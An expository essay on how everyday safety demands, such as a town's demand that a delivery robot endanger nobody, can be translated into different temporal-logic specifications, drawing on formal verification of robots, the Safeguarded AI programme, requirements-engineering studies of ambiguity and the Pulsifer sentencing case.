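# Ambiguity in Everyday Safety Demands and the Clarifying Questions Machines Ask About Them

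## What it takes to turn a plain safety demand into a formula

In formal verification, a computer program called the verifier proves that a system will behave acceptably. The verifier needs a formula, called the specification, that defines acceptable behaviour. Most of the people a system could hurt have no training in logic, and they state their safety demands in ordinary sentences. Somebody therefore has to translate each sentence into a formula, and a single sentence often has several possible translations that permit different behaviour. Requirements engineers, linguists, legal philosophers and psychologists have each studied parts of this translation. Researchers now also build language models that ask people which meaning they meant.

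Suppose a town is about to let a wheeled delivery robot onto its streets, and the residents ask for one thing: the delivery robot must not endanger anyone. One engineer writes the demand down like this:

> G ∀p (Moving → ¬Touches(p))

In words: at every moment, and for every person p, if the robot is moving then it is not touching p. Call this the contact formula. A colleague keeps that condition and adds another:

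> G ∀p ((Moving → ¬Touches(p)) ∧ (Halts → ∃m Avoids(p, m)))

The addition means that whenever the robot stops, each person still has some manoeuvre m, such as braking or swerving, that avoids a crash with it. We call this the escape formula.

Suppose the robot is halfway across a cycle lane when its sensors detect a cyclist four metres away. It brakes and stands still in the lane. The cyclist can neither stop in time nor get round, and hits it. This sequence of events satisfies the contact formula, because the robot was stationary when the two touched, but it violates the escape formula. A company could correctly prove that its robot satisfies the contact formula, and the robot could still put a cyclist in hospital this way.

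Both formulas are simplified versions of properties from robotics. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) defined four meanings of not colliding and proved each separately. Static safety covers only stationary obstacles. Passive safety, the pattern for the contact formula, allows a collision only if the robot has already stopped, though they note that such a robot can still "go kamikaze" and stop in unsafe places. Passive friendly safety, the pattern for the escape formula, also requires the robot to leave other traffic enough room to avoid a collision. Passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible for what is in front of it and beside it, while whoever hits it from behind is responsible for that collision.

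Passive safety requires knowing only a top speed for the moving obstacles. Passive friendly safety also requires knowing their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time, so an engineer who picks the escape formula has to find out how well cyclists brake. Even that formula may fall short of what the residents meant. A robot would still satisfy it if it stopped in an empty lane one evening, stood there unlit for an hour, and then brought down a cyclist who was at home when it stopped.

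### The notation

The two formulas use a few symbols. G, F and U belong to temporal logic and describe a trace, which is a recorded or imagined sequence of events on which a formula is true or false.

| Symbol | Read as | Everyday sentence | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | The robot is not moving. | ¬Moving |
| ∧ | and | The light is red and the robot is waiting. | Red ∧ Waiting |
| → | if–then | If the light is red, the robot waits. | Red → Waiting |
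| ∀ | for all | Every parcel has a label. | ∀x (Parcel(x) → Label(x)) |
| ∃ | there exists | Someone is on the crossing. | ∃p OnCrossing(p) |
| G | always | The lid always stays shut. | G Shut |
| F | eventually | The parcel arrives eventually. | F Delivered |
| U | until | The robot waits until the light is green. | Waiting U Green |
| F≤t | within time t | The parcel arrives within thirty minutes. | F≤30min Delivered |
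| P≤ε | with probability at most ε | At most one parcel in a thousand gets lost. | P≤0.001 (F Lost) |

Some of these behave differently from the English words beside them. An if–then formula is true whenever its if-part is false, so the rule about red lights cannot be broken while the light is green. F without a time bound is true even if a parcel takes ninety years to arrive. The standard U requires that the light eventually turn green, which a person saying "wait until it's green" does not promise. Someone also has to choose the value of ε, a small number.

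The length of the trace also matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on agents that run on language models, defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula over the trace of a plan. A plan is a finite list of actions, so "always" applies only up to the last step. If the robot's plan ends with "stop in the lane", the crash two seconds later is not on the trace, and even a formula that forbids every contact is true.

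### World model, specification, verifier

Proofs of this kind have long existed for aircraft controllers and similar machinery. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI systems in general should have them too. Its framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the robot, it would cover the street layout, the robot's braking distance, and the things that pedestrians and cyclists might do. The specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour is acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it fails.

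Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that the brakes come on when the camera shows a red light. Safety demands are mostly about what then happens to people. Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting what each will do. The verifier then has to check the system against every behaviour in the set.

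The paper also ranks ways of getting a specification on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if it worked. At level 2, the specification stays in natural language and a black-box AI system interprets it, so nobody can inspect the choice between the contact formula and the escape formula. Either formula, written by hand for one limited property, belongs at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

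A proof inherits every error in its specification because the verifier receives only a system, a world model and a formula. It cannot compare the formula with the residents' sentence, which it never receives. Mitsch and colleagues contrast this with testing. Testers can work from a loose requirement such as "a robot should not collide with obstacles", which leaves some room for interpretation, but a theorem prover needs a formula that leaves none. A tester who sees the robot brake directly in front of a cyclist can object even if no written rule covers it.

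Errors in the world model also undermine a proof, and Mitsch and colleagues concede that verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. A monitor on the running robot can partly remedy this by comparing sensor readings with what the model allows and raising an alarm when they disagree. But sensor readings cannot show that the formula missed what the residents meant, so a monitor for the contact formula would have logged the cyclist's crash as normal operation.

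A slightly wrong formula is more dangerous in a more capable system. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track it well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in. A route planner that minimises delivery time, subject only to the contact formula, will cut across cycle lanes and brake late whenever that saves a few seconds.

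Language models can attempt the translation, but on one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of their translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original. Most translations are well-formed, so a syntax checker does not catch errors in meaning. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main claims the lowest grade of certainty, and newer models may do better. The more basic problem is that scoring translations this way assumes each sentence has one correct formula. The residents' demand has at least two possible formulas, and a translator that picks one without telling the residents makes a decision that should have been theirs.

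Watching how people behave and inferring what they want is not enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions (numerical scores for how good an outcome is). They answer the general worry about specifications by noting that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They add that better AI should help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates differ, such as the crash in the cycle lane.

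The framework's definition allows a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. With a set, the cautious course is to prove that the system satisfies every specification in it. For the robot, proving the escape formula is enough, because any behaviour that satisfies it also satisfies the contact formula. However, the robot may then have fewer places to stop and perhaps cannot serve some narrow streets at all. Some other pairs of formulas contradict each other, so no robot can satisfy both.

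A distribution assigns a probability to each possible formula. Suppose the engineers think it 70 per cent likely that the residents meant the contact formula and 30 per cent likely that they meant the escape formula. If the robot always satisfies the contact formula but breaks the escape formula on one trip in a hundred, the chance that a given trip breaks whichever rule the residents meant is 0.3 × 0.01, or three in a thousand. That result is only as good as the engineers' 70 and 30 per cent estimates, and the obvious way to improve those is to ask the residents.

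### What the British programme asks for

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million behind it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the United Kingdom. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, set out to build a "gatekeeper": an AI safeguard that lets another AI system act only within specifications that people have agreed on. The thesis contains a sample specification, which in slightly simpler notation is

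> P(∃v (Harmed(v, AI acts) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, AI does nothing))) < 10⁻⁴

There must be less than a one in ten thousand chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Small choices in this formula have large effects. The symbol ∃ means that there is at least one such person, so an accident that injures twenty people counts the same as an accident that injures one. The bound also applies to a single run of the world model, so someone has to decide how long a run lasts. If a run is one delivery and the robot makes fifty a day, the formula allows about one harmful delivery every 200 days. If a run is a year, it allows one harmful year in ten thousand. Defining "Harmed" is a further problem with its own literature.

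Dalrymple saw a danger that a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications might be used with specifications that the people affected had too little say in. The thesis therefore included processes for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications. Stakeholders here are the people a system affects, whose safety demands should be collected, and lay stakeholders are those without training in logic. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for this work. Its questions were which tools best support representative input and collective decisions about specifications and risk thresholds, and which bargaining methods could handle differences that discussion doesn't resolve.

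The programme's aims have changed since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its machine-learning strand because frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. The programme planned to widen its toolkit from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. Ammann's May 2026 thesis in *Safeguarded AI* records that £18 million moved from machine learning to tooling. It also abandons the idea that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The goal is now to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

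Specifications matter more in the new plan than in the old one. AI agents are meant to search for proofs in huge numbers and a small trusted program to check them, so people must still judge whether the formula is the right one. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The thesis therefore lists elicitation among its goals, which means helping stakeholders state their requirements even when their knowledge is tacit, partial or spread over several parties. It is less clear how soon the programme will test this with lay people. One early candidate for a demonstration is the specification of a secure firewall, which mostly concerns engineers who can read formulas.

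### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

One reason a sentence can fail to determine a single formula is ambiguity. A sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more readings, which are distinct meanings that each yield a different formula. For example, "The robot must stop for pedestrians and cyclists on the crossing" has two readings. If "on the crossing" describes both groups, the robot may drive past a pedestrian on the pavement. If it describes only the cyclists, the robot must stop for every pedestrian it meets.

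"The robot must go slowly near children" has a different defect. The word "near" is vague, which means it has one meaning but borderline cases. Everybody agrees that half a metre is near and a hundred metres is not, but at six metres people start to disagree. An engineer can draw a line at five metres, but the meaning of "near" doesn't determine that distance, and a child at 5.1 metres is hardly safer than a child at 4.9. Dalrymple and colleagues class "harm" as vague because people dispute whether certain cases count.

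The natural formula for "The robot must report every collision" is G (Collision → F≤t Report), but the sentence does not give a value for the time limit t or specify who should get the report. These details cannot be worked out from the wording, and the person who spoke the sentence may never have thought about them.

Requirements engineers use much finer classifications, but this one is enough to analyze the residents' demand. The demand is ambiguous because "endanger" can mean causing an injury or merely exposing someone to the risk of one. On the second reading, it is also vague about how much risk is too much, and it specifies no period over which to add up the risk.

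## What requirements engineers know about ambiguous wording

Requirements engineers write down what a system has to do before other people build it, and they mostly work from ordinary prose. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites a survey of businesses in which 71.8 per cent of the documents available for analysis were in everyday language and only 5.3 per cent in a formalised one. The handbook sorts ambiguous sentences by what causes the extra reading. The table applies its categories to the delivery robot.

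| Kind | Source of the readings | Safety demand | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | Pressing the red button must turn the alarm off. | The press silences the alarm that is sounding now, or it disables the alarm for good. |
| Syntactic | The words can group in several ways | The robot must slow down when it is dark and people are about or the road is wet. | On a wet road at noon the robot must slow down, or it need not. |
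| Semantic | The grammar is clear but the logical form is not | Every robot must have a human supervisor. | One person watches the whole fleet, or each robot has somebody, perhaps a different person each time. |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on context, such as what a pronoun refers to | Robots must keep out of cycle lanes when they are busy. | The lanes are busy, or the robots are. |
| Language error | The writer slips and the reader has to guess | Every robot must have their stop button. | Each robot carries its own button, or one button stops them all. |
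| Domain-dependent | Only someone who knows the subject sees a second reading | The robot must stop if anyone stays within two metres of it for more than three seconds. | Every distance reading in those three seconds must be under two metres, or only the average must be. |

The categories overlap. The alarm demand follows an example in Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*. They note that words with several related meanings cause much more trouble in requirements than words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank". Readers rarely confuse a river bank with a lender, but they need detailed knowledge of the system to tell silencing an alarm from disabling it.

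Language errors matter most when the speaker and the listener have different habits. By the strict rule that Berry and colleagues follow, "only" modifies the word right after it, so "I only saw one movie today" means that the speaker saw a film without hearing it. Two people understand each other if they both follow the rule or both ignore it, but an engineer who follows it may misunderstand a resident who dictates a demand without following it.

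Domain-dependent ambiguity is the hardest kind to spot. The handbook's example, which comes from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, is an instruction to shut off the pumps if the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". This could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers took it to be the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. In still water all four are the same, but this tank had large, fast waves. Whenever a trough dipped below 100 metres, the condition failed, so the water could get dangerously high with the pumps still running.

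The robot's two-metre rule has the same flaw if its distance sensor is jittery. A child can stand just inside the line for a minute, and one stray reading of 2.1 metres every couple of seconds will keep restarting the timer.

### The reading nobody notices

The pump engineers' error is called unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Berry and colleagues admit that they made it too, seeing no ambiguity in the pump sentence because nothing in the preceding text mentioned waves. They report that the requirements specialist Don Gause counts this error among the five most important sources of requirements failure. Asking reviewers whether a sentence is ambiguous does not solve the problem, since a reviewer who has seen only one meaning will answer no.

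Kamsties and colleagues tested whether writing a formal specification helps people notice ambiguities, since it makes them commit to one reading. In experiments at two German universities, students who turned a requirements document into a model in a specification language detected 9 per cent of its ambiguities. Inspecting the document with the researchers' own techniques raised that to between 18 and 25 per cent.

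The modellers' silent guesses were correct for 72 per cent of the ambiguities, so up to 28 per cent may have gone into the model wrong. Kamsties and colleagues call the result of such a mistake an "unambiguously wrong" requirement. It looks precise, and the client's own experts often cannot read the notation well enough to see that it differs from what they meant.

Their inspection techniques give reviewers a checklist of ambiguity types and have them answer the questions they would face if they were modelling the system, without building the model. One of their examples is a safety system for nuclear power plants, which sends a signal to start emergency measures when the pressure falls too low. An operator can block the signal by pressing a button, but "a manual block" is allowed only while the pressure is below a certain threshold. A reviewer who has to write down how this rule relates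 to the others will find that "manual block" could mean either pressing the button or the blocked state that follows. If it means pressing the button, the signal can stay blocked after the pressure rises back above the threshold, and the system may then fail to respond to the next emergency.

Even with checklists, reviewers missed most of the ambiguities. A team of three, spending four and a half hours in total, found 18 per cent with a general checklist and 25 per cent with one tailored to the type of system. In one document, readers needed to know the project's context to spot 54 of the ambiguities, while 4 were purely linguistic. If the modelling result applied there, up to 16 of those 58 would have led to wrong formulas.

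The paper does not give the number of participants, which is left to Kamsties's dissertation, and students may be worse at spotting ambiguity than professionals. However, the results of a small test that included professionals were not encouraging. In *Ambiguity Detection*, Gleich, Creighton and Kof gave about a hundred sentences from real requirements documents to eleven readers, five of them requirements engineers and consultants at Siemens. None had been trained to detect ambiguity. On average, a reader marked only 19 per cent of the passages that at least one of the eleven had marked. Some of the disagreement was a matter of taste, as when one reader objected to the word "shall".

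### Ambiguity that divides readers

Overlooking a second meaning does no harm if everyone understands the sentence as the speaker intended. Judging ambiguity by grammar alone greatly exaggerates the problem. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) ran 102 Dutch requirements through a parser, which found an average of 33 possible structures per sentence. Only one sentence had a single structure. Most people would never think of most of these structures, but three professionals who wrote down their interpretations of the same 102 requirements still disagreed about 66 of them.

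Chantree (2007), in *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements*, calls an ambiguity nocuous if readers interpret it differently and innocuous if they interpret it the same way. On this view, only human readers can show which kind a sentence contains. Chantree therefore took sentences from real requirements in which the scope of "and" or "or" was unclear, and asked seventeen judges to interpret each one. "The robot must avoid small children and dogs" has the same structure. Given that sentence, a judge could answer that "small" covers both nouns, that it covers only the children, or that the sentence is ambiguous enough to cause misunderstanding.

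A threshold turns the answers into a pass-or-fail test. Suppose that fourteen of the seventeen apply "small" to both, two apply it only to the children, and one calls the sentence ambiguous. The most common interpretation then has 82 per cent of the answers. The sentence passes if the threshold is 75 per cent, but if it is 90 per cent, the sentence fails and somebody has to rewrite it. Chantree leaves the threshold adjustable and recommends a high one for safety-critical systems. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) applies the same idea to pronouns that different readers resolve differently.

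The number seventeen comes from a calculation about careless answers. If eleven judges choose between two readings by tossing a coin, the chance that at most two of them depart from a given reading is

> (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ = 67/2048 ≈ 3.3%

If nine or more out of eleven agree on that reading, the agreement is unlikely to be luck. Chantree expected about a third of the answers to be "ambiguous" and multiplied eleven by 1.5 to make up for them.

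That is enough to show the judges were not guessing, but it is a weak guarantee for a safety rule. Suppose one resident in six would read a sentence differently from the rest. Seventeen residents picked at random would still all agree about 4.5 per cent of the time. With ten readers, the number in an older test that Berry and colleagues attribute to Davis, that rises to 16 per cent. Chantree's judges were also academics with specialist knowledge of computing, not a random sample of a town's residents, and they saw each sentence without its context.

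Readers can also agree on a wrong interpretation. The pump sentence would probably count as innocuous among people who know nothing about the waves, because they would all misread it in the same way. A survey can show that readers disagree about what a demand means, but somebody still has to ask the person who made it what they meant.

### What an ambiguity can bring out in conversation

Analysts who ask such questions often learn more than what the wording meant. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, simulated 34 interviews in which an analyst asked customers about software they would like to have. The customers were eleven experts in fields such as medicine and art history, and seven software engineers. The analyst noted every remark that seemed unclear, had several possible meanings or clashed with what he had understood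 so far, 232 in all.

One customer wanted an app that showed how long the next bus would take and where it was. The analyst did not see why the location mattered, so he asked. The customer explained that a late bus might be far away or stuck in traffic, and in a traffic jam he would want to travel some other way. He had never stated this goal. Ferrari and colleagues call such information tacit knowledge, which the speaker has but does not pass on, often because it seems too obvious or unimportant to mention. By their count, 75 per cent of the ambiguous remarks by software engineers and 84 per cent of those by the other experts brought out tacit knowledge. Most of the rest led to something new to both the customer and the analyst, such as a requirement nobody had thought of.

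It is easy to read too much into these figures. "Ambiguity" here includes technical terms that the analyst didn't know, the researchers did the classifying themselves, and they say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would matter for the robot. For example, a resident might say that the robot mustn't stop "by the school gate", and an engineer might ask how far "by" extends. The resident might then explain that the concern is parents reversing out of the car park at half past three. Analysing the word "by" would not have revealed this concern, which may change the formula more than any distance would.

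Analysts learn nothing from an ambiguity they don't notice, though a later remark sometimes exposes it. One customer asked for windscreen wipers with "tap control", and the analyst pictured a driver tapping with a hand. The mistake came out only because the customer later said that he didn't want to use his hands. He meant tapping sounds made with the voice. Misreadings that no later remark contradicted are missing from the 232. This is a good reason to follow Tjong, Hartley and Berry's advice to ask the client about an ambiguity detected in the client's document.

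### How much harm ambiguity does in practice

There is surprisingly little evidence that ambiguous requirements wreck projects, although all this suggests that they should. De Bruijn and Dekkers took their 102 requirements from a data-processing system that was cancelled in 2009 after using more than 40,000 working hours, against an estimate of 10,000. Independent testers had found over 100 blocking faults, and the contractor was convinced that ambiguity was an important cause.

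The researchers traced 40 of the most serious faults to their origins. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of a requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. Only one fault met these conditions. It came from a requirement that batch processing finish "within a reasonable time frame", which is vague rather than ambiguous in the sense used here. Work on that fault took about 550 hours, or 2 per cent of the overrun. Of the other faults, 27 were implementation errors and five concerned things that no requirement mentioned.

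One cancelled project could be a fluke, but a comparison of 40 industrial projects points the same way. The level of ambiguity in the requirements did not correlate with success, and ambiguity did not lead to more defects in testing. Yet practitioners at MBDA Italy, which works in a safety-critical field, rate ambiguity among both the most severe and the most frequent defects in requirements. Their experience gives that judgement some weight, but it doesn't settle the matter, since the contractor on the cancelled project was experienced too.

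The ambiguity did so little damage in the cancelled project because everyone knew from the start that the document was unclear. The contractor spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design to settle what the sentences meant. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a document that looks good would be more dangerous, because developers would question it less. Their method also misses cases where developers and testers misread a sentence in the same way, because nobody reports a fault.

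Most of this protection disappears once a specification has been translated for a verifier. The testers in the cancelled project worked from the original requirements, so a second group of people read the sentences after the software existed, but a verifier never sees them. Contracts also get a second reading. Berry and colleagues describe an old legal rule under which courts interpret an ambiguous contract against the party who wrote it, which presupposes that a court will reread the wording. And a formula with a proof attached looks about as good as a document can, which is the situation that worries de Bruijn and Dekkers.

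The more ambiguous demands there are, the more likely an engineer is to misread at least one. Suppose a town makes ten such demands and an engineer has a 72 per cent chance of reading each one correctly, as the students did, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4 per cent. An ordinary project can succeed despite several misread requirements if people find and fix them along the way. A robot that provably obeys the wrong rule will keep obeying it until someone gets hurt or checks the rule.

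So the reassuring findings apply to projects in which people keep talking and testing, and are weak evidence about a formula that nobody compares with the original sentence again. A town could hold workshops before the translation and hire testers after the proof. Rewording the demands also helps, within limits. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements using the handbook's rules, which took half a day and nearly doubled their average length, from 25 words to 46. The three professionals then agreed on four of them. The fifth contained a vague word, and removing it would have forced the developers into a specific design the customer had not asked for.

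*Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* (2019) points out that formal specifications are occasionally ambiguous too, for instance when it is unclear which real-world things an expression stands for. Someone has to connect Touches(p) in the contact formula to a sensor on the robot's bumper, and in doing so decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a trailing coat counts as part of the person wearing it.

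## How "every", "not", "may" and probability change a rule

A safety demand can have several readings even if a town and its engineers agree on what counts as a robot, an operator and a collision. Words such as "every", "a", "not" and "may" each apply to part of the sentence, which linguists call the word's scope, and English often leaves open how far it extends. In a formula, the order of the symbols fixes every scope, so whoever writes it has to choose one reading.

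### "Every", "not" and "may"

Suppose the residents demand that every robot has an operator who can stop it. Like the earlier demand for a human supervisor, this has two readings:

> One each: ∀r (Robot(r) → ∃o (Operator(o) ∧ CanStop(o, r)))
>
> One for all: ∃o (Operator(o) ∧ ∀r (Robot(r) → CanStop(o, r)))

A company with three robots and three operators, each holding the remote control for a different robot, satisfies the one-each formula but violates the one-for-all formula. If a bad software update sends the whole fleet into the road, all three operators may have to react in time, whereas one person could stop every robot under the one-for-all formula.

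The verb "can" adds another choice when robots have to cooperate. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give two translations of "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Their logic has an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means that the group A has a strategy that works whatever everybody else does. For two rovers the translations are:

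> Separately: ⟨⟨R1⟩⟩ G ¬Hazard1 ∧ ⟨⟨R2⟩⟩ G ¬Hazard2
>
> Together: ⟨⟨R1, R2⟩⟩ G ¬Hazard

Suppose two delivery robots meet on a narrow towpath, and each can stay out of the canal only if the other gives way. Together they can guarantee that both stay out, but neither robot can guarantee this alone.

In "All exits must not be blocked", the question is whether "not" applies to each exit or to "all":

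> Every exit clear: G ∀e (Exit(e) → ¬Blocked(e))
>
> Some exit clear: G ¬∀e (Exit(e) → Blocked(e))

A robot that parks across one of a shop's three exits breaks the every-exit rule but not the some-exit rule, which only requires at least one clear exit at each moment. Moving the G produces yet another rule:

> One exit always clear: ∃e G (Exit(e) ∧ ¬Blocked(e))

A robot that unloads at each of the three doors in turn always leaves two clear, so it obeys the some-exit rule. But no door stays clear all day, so a fire plan that sends everyone to the back door will fail if the fire starts while the robot is unloading there.

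"The robot may not stop at the crossing" could be a prohibition or a warning, because "may" can express either permission or possibility. To write both down, let E mean "on at least one trace that the world model allows":

> Prohibition: ¬E F StopsAtCrossing
>
> Warning: E ¬F StopsAtCrossing

The prohibition rules out every trace on which the robot stops at the crossing. The warning is true if there is a trace on which it never stops there. A robot that stops there on some trips and rolls through on others makes the warning true and breaks the prohibition. Suppose a resident who wants the robot to stop every time sees it roll through and writes this sentence on a feedback form. If an engineer reads her sentence as a prohibition and proves that the robot satisfies it, the robot will never stop there.

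In each of these pairs, one formula implies the other, provided there is at least one exit and at least one possible trace. With the escape formula, an engineer could prove the stronger version and skip the clarifying question. The same approach works for the exits, with some loss of convenience. For the operators, it creates a new danger, because one stolen password could halt the whole fleet in the middle of the road. At the crossing, people would get hurt if the stronger formula were enforced.

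### "Not A, B and C" in the Supreme Court

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the justices divided six to three over what "not" does to a list. Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced a minimum sentence of 15 years. A provision that lawyers call the safety valve lets a judge go below such a minimum if the defendant meets five criteria. Under the first, 18 U.S.C. § 3553(f)(1), the court must find that the defendant "does not have":

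- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out points from 1-point offences;
- (B) a prior 3-point offence; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offence.

Federal sentencing guidelines assign three points to an earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months, two points to one of at least 60 days, and one point to anything shorter. Pulsifer had two 3-point offences and therefore six points, so A and B were true of him. He had no 2-point violent offence, so C was false. The provision has two readings:

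> Joint: ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C)
>
> Separate: ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C

He met the criterion on the joint reading because he lacked one of the three items, but failed it on the separate reading because he had the other two, either of which was enough to fail. Federal appeals courts had already split four to three in favour of the separate reading.

Justice Kagan's majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh and Barrett, adopted the separate reading. It accepted that grammar permits both readings. "Don't drink and drive" bans only the combination, whereas someone who is "not free on Saturday and Sunday" is probably busy on both days. The majority relied instead on the content of the three items. Anybody with a 3-point offence and a 2-point offence has at least five points, so B and C together imply A. The joint formula therefore reduces to ¬(B ∧ C), which makes A redundant.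 The joint reading would also help a defendant with several violent 3-point offences but no 2-point offence, while excluding someone with just one offence of each kind.

Pulsifer replied that a very old conviction could still be a 3-point offence while adding nothing to the total, so A would still have an effect. The majority answered that an offence that adds no points is not a 3-point offence. Justice Gorsuch, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reader would take "and" to join the three items. He pointed out that Congress had used "or" in three neighbouring criteria where one trait was enough to disqualify someone.

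Gorsuch cited an estimate that about 66 per cent of drug offenders would be eligible on the joint reading and 44 per cent on the separate one. One person affected was Navorias Sapp, whom a trial judge had sentenced to 84 months. After *Pulsifer*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), an appeals court that had earlier favoured the joint reading, agreed that this sentence was an error and that the 15-year minimum applied.

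The majority's argument about A also works for some robot rules, such as "The robot must not block the pavement, the ramp and the bus stop." If the robot is a metre long and the three places are far apart, it can't block them all at once, so the joint formula forbids nothing. An engineer can use the world model to check whether any possible trace violates a formula. If none does, the formula is probably not what the residents meant. The test doesn't help if the robot could block all three, because both formulas then forbid something.

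The Court treated the choice as a matter of context. Researchers have also measured how ordinary people understand such lists. In an experiment by Jasbi, Bermudez and Davidson, 149 English speakers picked cards in answer to questions such as which card "doesn't have a cat and dog". More than half followed the joint reading, and a substantial group followed the separate one. In *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023) extended the list to three animals to match the statute. They showed people 15 cards with different combinations of a cat, a dog, an elephant and a turtle, and asked for every card that "does not have a cat, dog, and elephant". A joint reader selects 13 cards, and a separate reader selects only the card with the turtle on its own. Random clicking would hardly ever produce either answer, because there are 32,766 other possible selections.

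They recruited 500 Americans, kept the 367 who passed the attention and comprehension checks, and divided them among four wordings. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Barrett cited figures from a brief that Lee and others had filed in the case, which put support for the joint reading at more than 50 per cent and for the separate reading at 38 per cent. So the reading that became law was probably the less popular one. With figures like these, the wording would also fail Chantree's test for harmful ambiguity at a threshold of 75 per cent.

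The surrounding words rarely make the meaning clear either. Tobia and colleagues found 125 provisions in the United States Code with the same structure, and only two contained wording that fixed the reading, one as joint and the other as separate.

The majority doubted that "or" would have been clearer. A chef who orders food whenever the kitchen "does not have meat, produce, or bread" presumably orders as soon as one of them runs out. Actual usage nevertheless suggests that "or" is much safer for a prohibition. In a collection of American newspaper text, Tobia and colleagues found 107 cases of "not drink or smoke" and two of "not drink and smoke". For drinking and driving, where only the combination is dangerous, they found 299 cases with "and" and one with "or". Wells, Waldon and Schneider (2025), in *Scope Ambiguity Resolution of Negated Connectives in English Corpora*, annotated several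 hundred sentences, and their initial results fit the same pattern. "Not A or B" tends to mean neither, while "not A and B" is less predictable.

"Not" can also apply to only the first item in a list. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), which covers turning formal mathematics into fluent prose, gives the example "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime". This may mean that n is not both odd and prime, or that n is prime but not odd. The paper's remedy is to attach "not" directly to the predicate wherever possible. A town can do the same by repeating "must not" for each item: the robot must not block the pavement, must not block the ramp and must not block the bus stop.

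### Where the probability goes

Probability has a scope too. "The risk must be at most one in 10,000" could limit each person's risk or the risk that anyone at all comes to harm:

> Each person: ∀p P≤0.0001 (F Harmed(p))
>
> Anyone: P≤0.0001 (F ∃p Harmed(p))

Suppose 10,000 people live in the town, each has exactly a one in 10,000 chance of coming to harm over a year, and these risks are independent. A given person escapes harm with probability 0.9999. The chance that all 10,000 escape is that number multiplied by itself 10,000 times, so the chance that at least one person is harmed is

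> 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.632

The robots satisfy the each-person formula, but the chance that somebody gets hurt is 63 per cent, more than 6,000 times the limit in the anyone formula.

The risks need not be independent, and the sentence could also refer to the average risk:

> On average: (1/N) Σp P(F Harmed(p)) ≤ 0.0001

Σp is the sum of the risks to all N residents. The table shows four ways harm could occur in the town. The expected number of victims is one in every row.

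| How the harm falls | Highest risk to any one person | Chance that anyone is harmed | Formulas satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on each resident | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Each person, on average |
| On everybody at once, in a rare disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Each person, anyone, on average |
| On exactly one resident a year, at random | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | Each person, on average |
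| On one particular resident, with certainty | 100% | 100% | On average |

The average formula accepts a robot that is certain to run over the wheelchair user at number 12, as long as everyone else is perfectly safe. The anyone formula rejects that robot but accepts the rare disaster that harms the whole town because, like Dalrymple's sample specification, it does not count victims.

The anyone formula also becomes harder to satisfy as the town grows. In a town of 10,000, engineers who know nothing about how the risks are related can guarantee it by keeping each resident's risk below one in 100 million. In a city of a million, the figure would be one in 10 billion. A company might well be able to prove the each-person formula but not the anyone formula, which gives it a motive to prefer the weaker reading.

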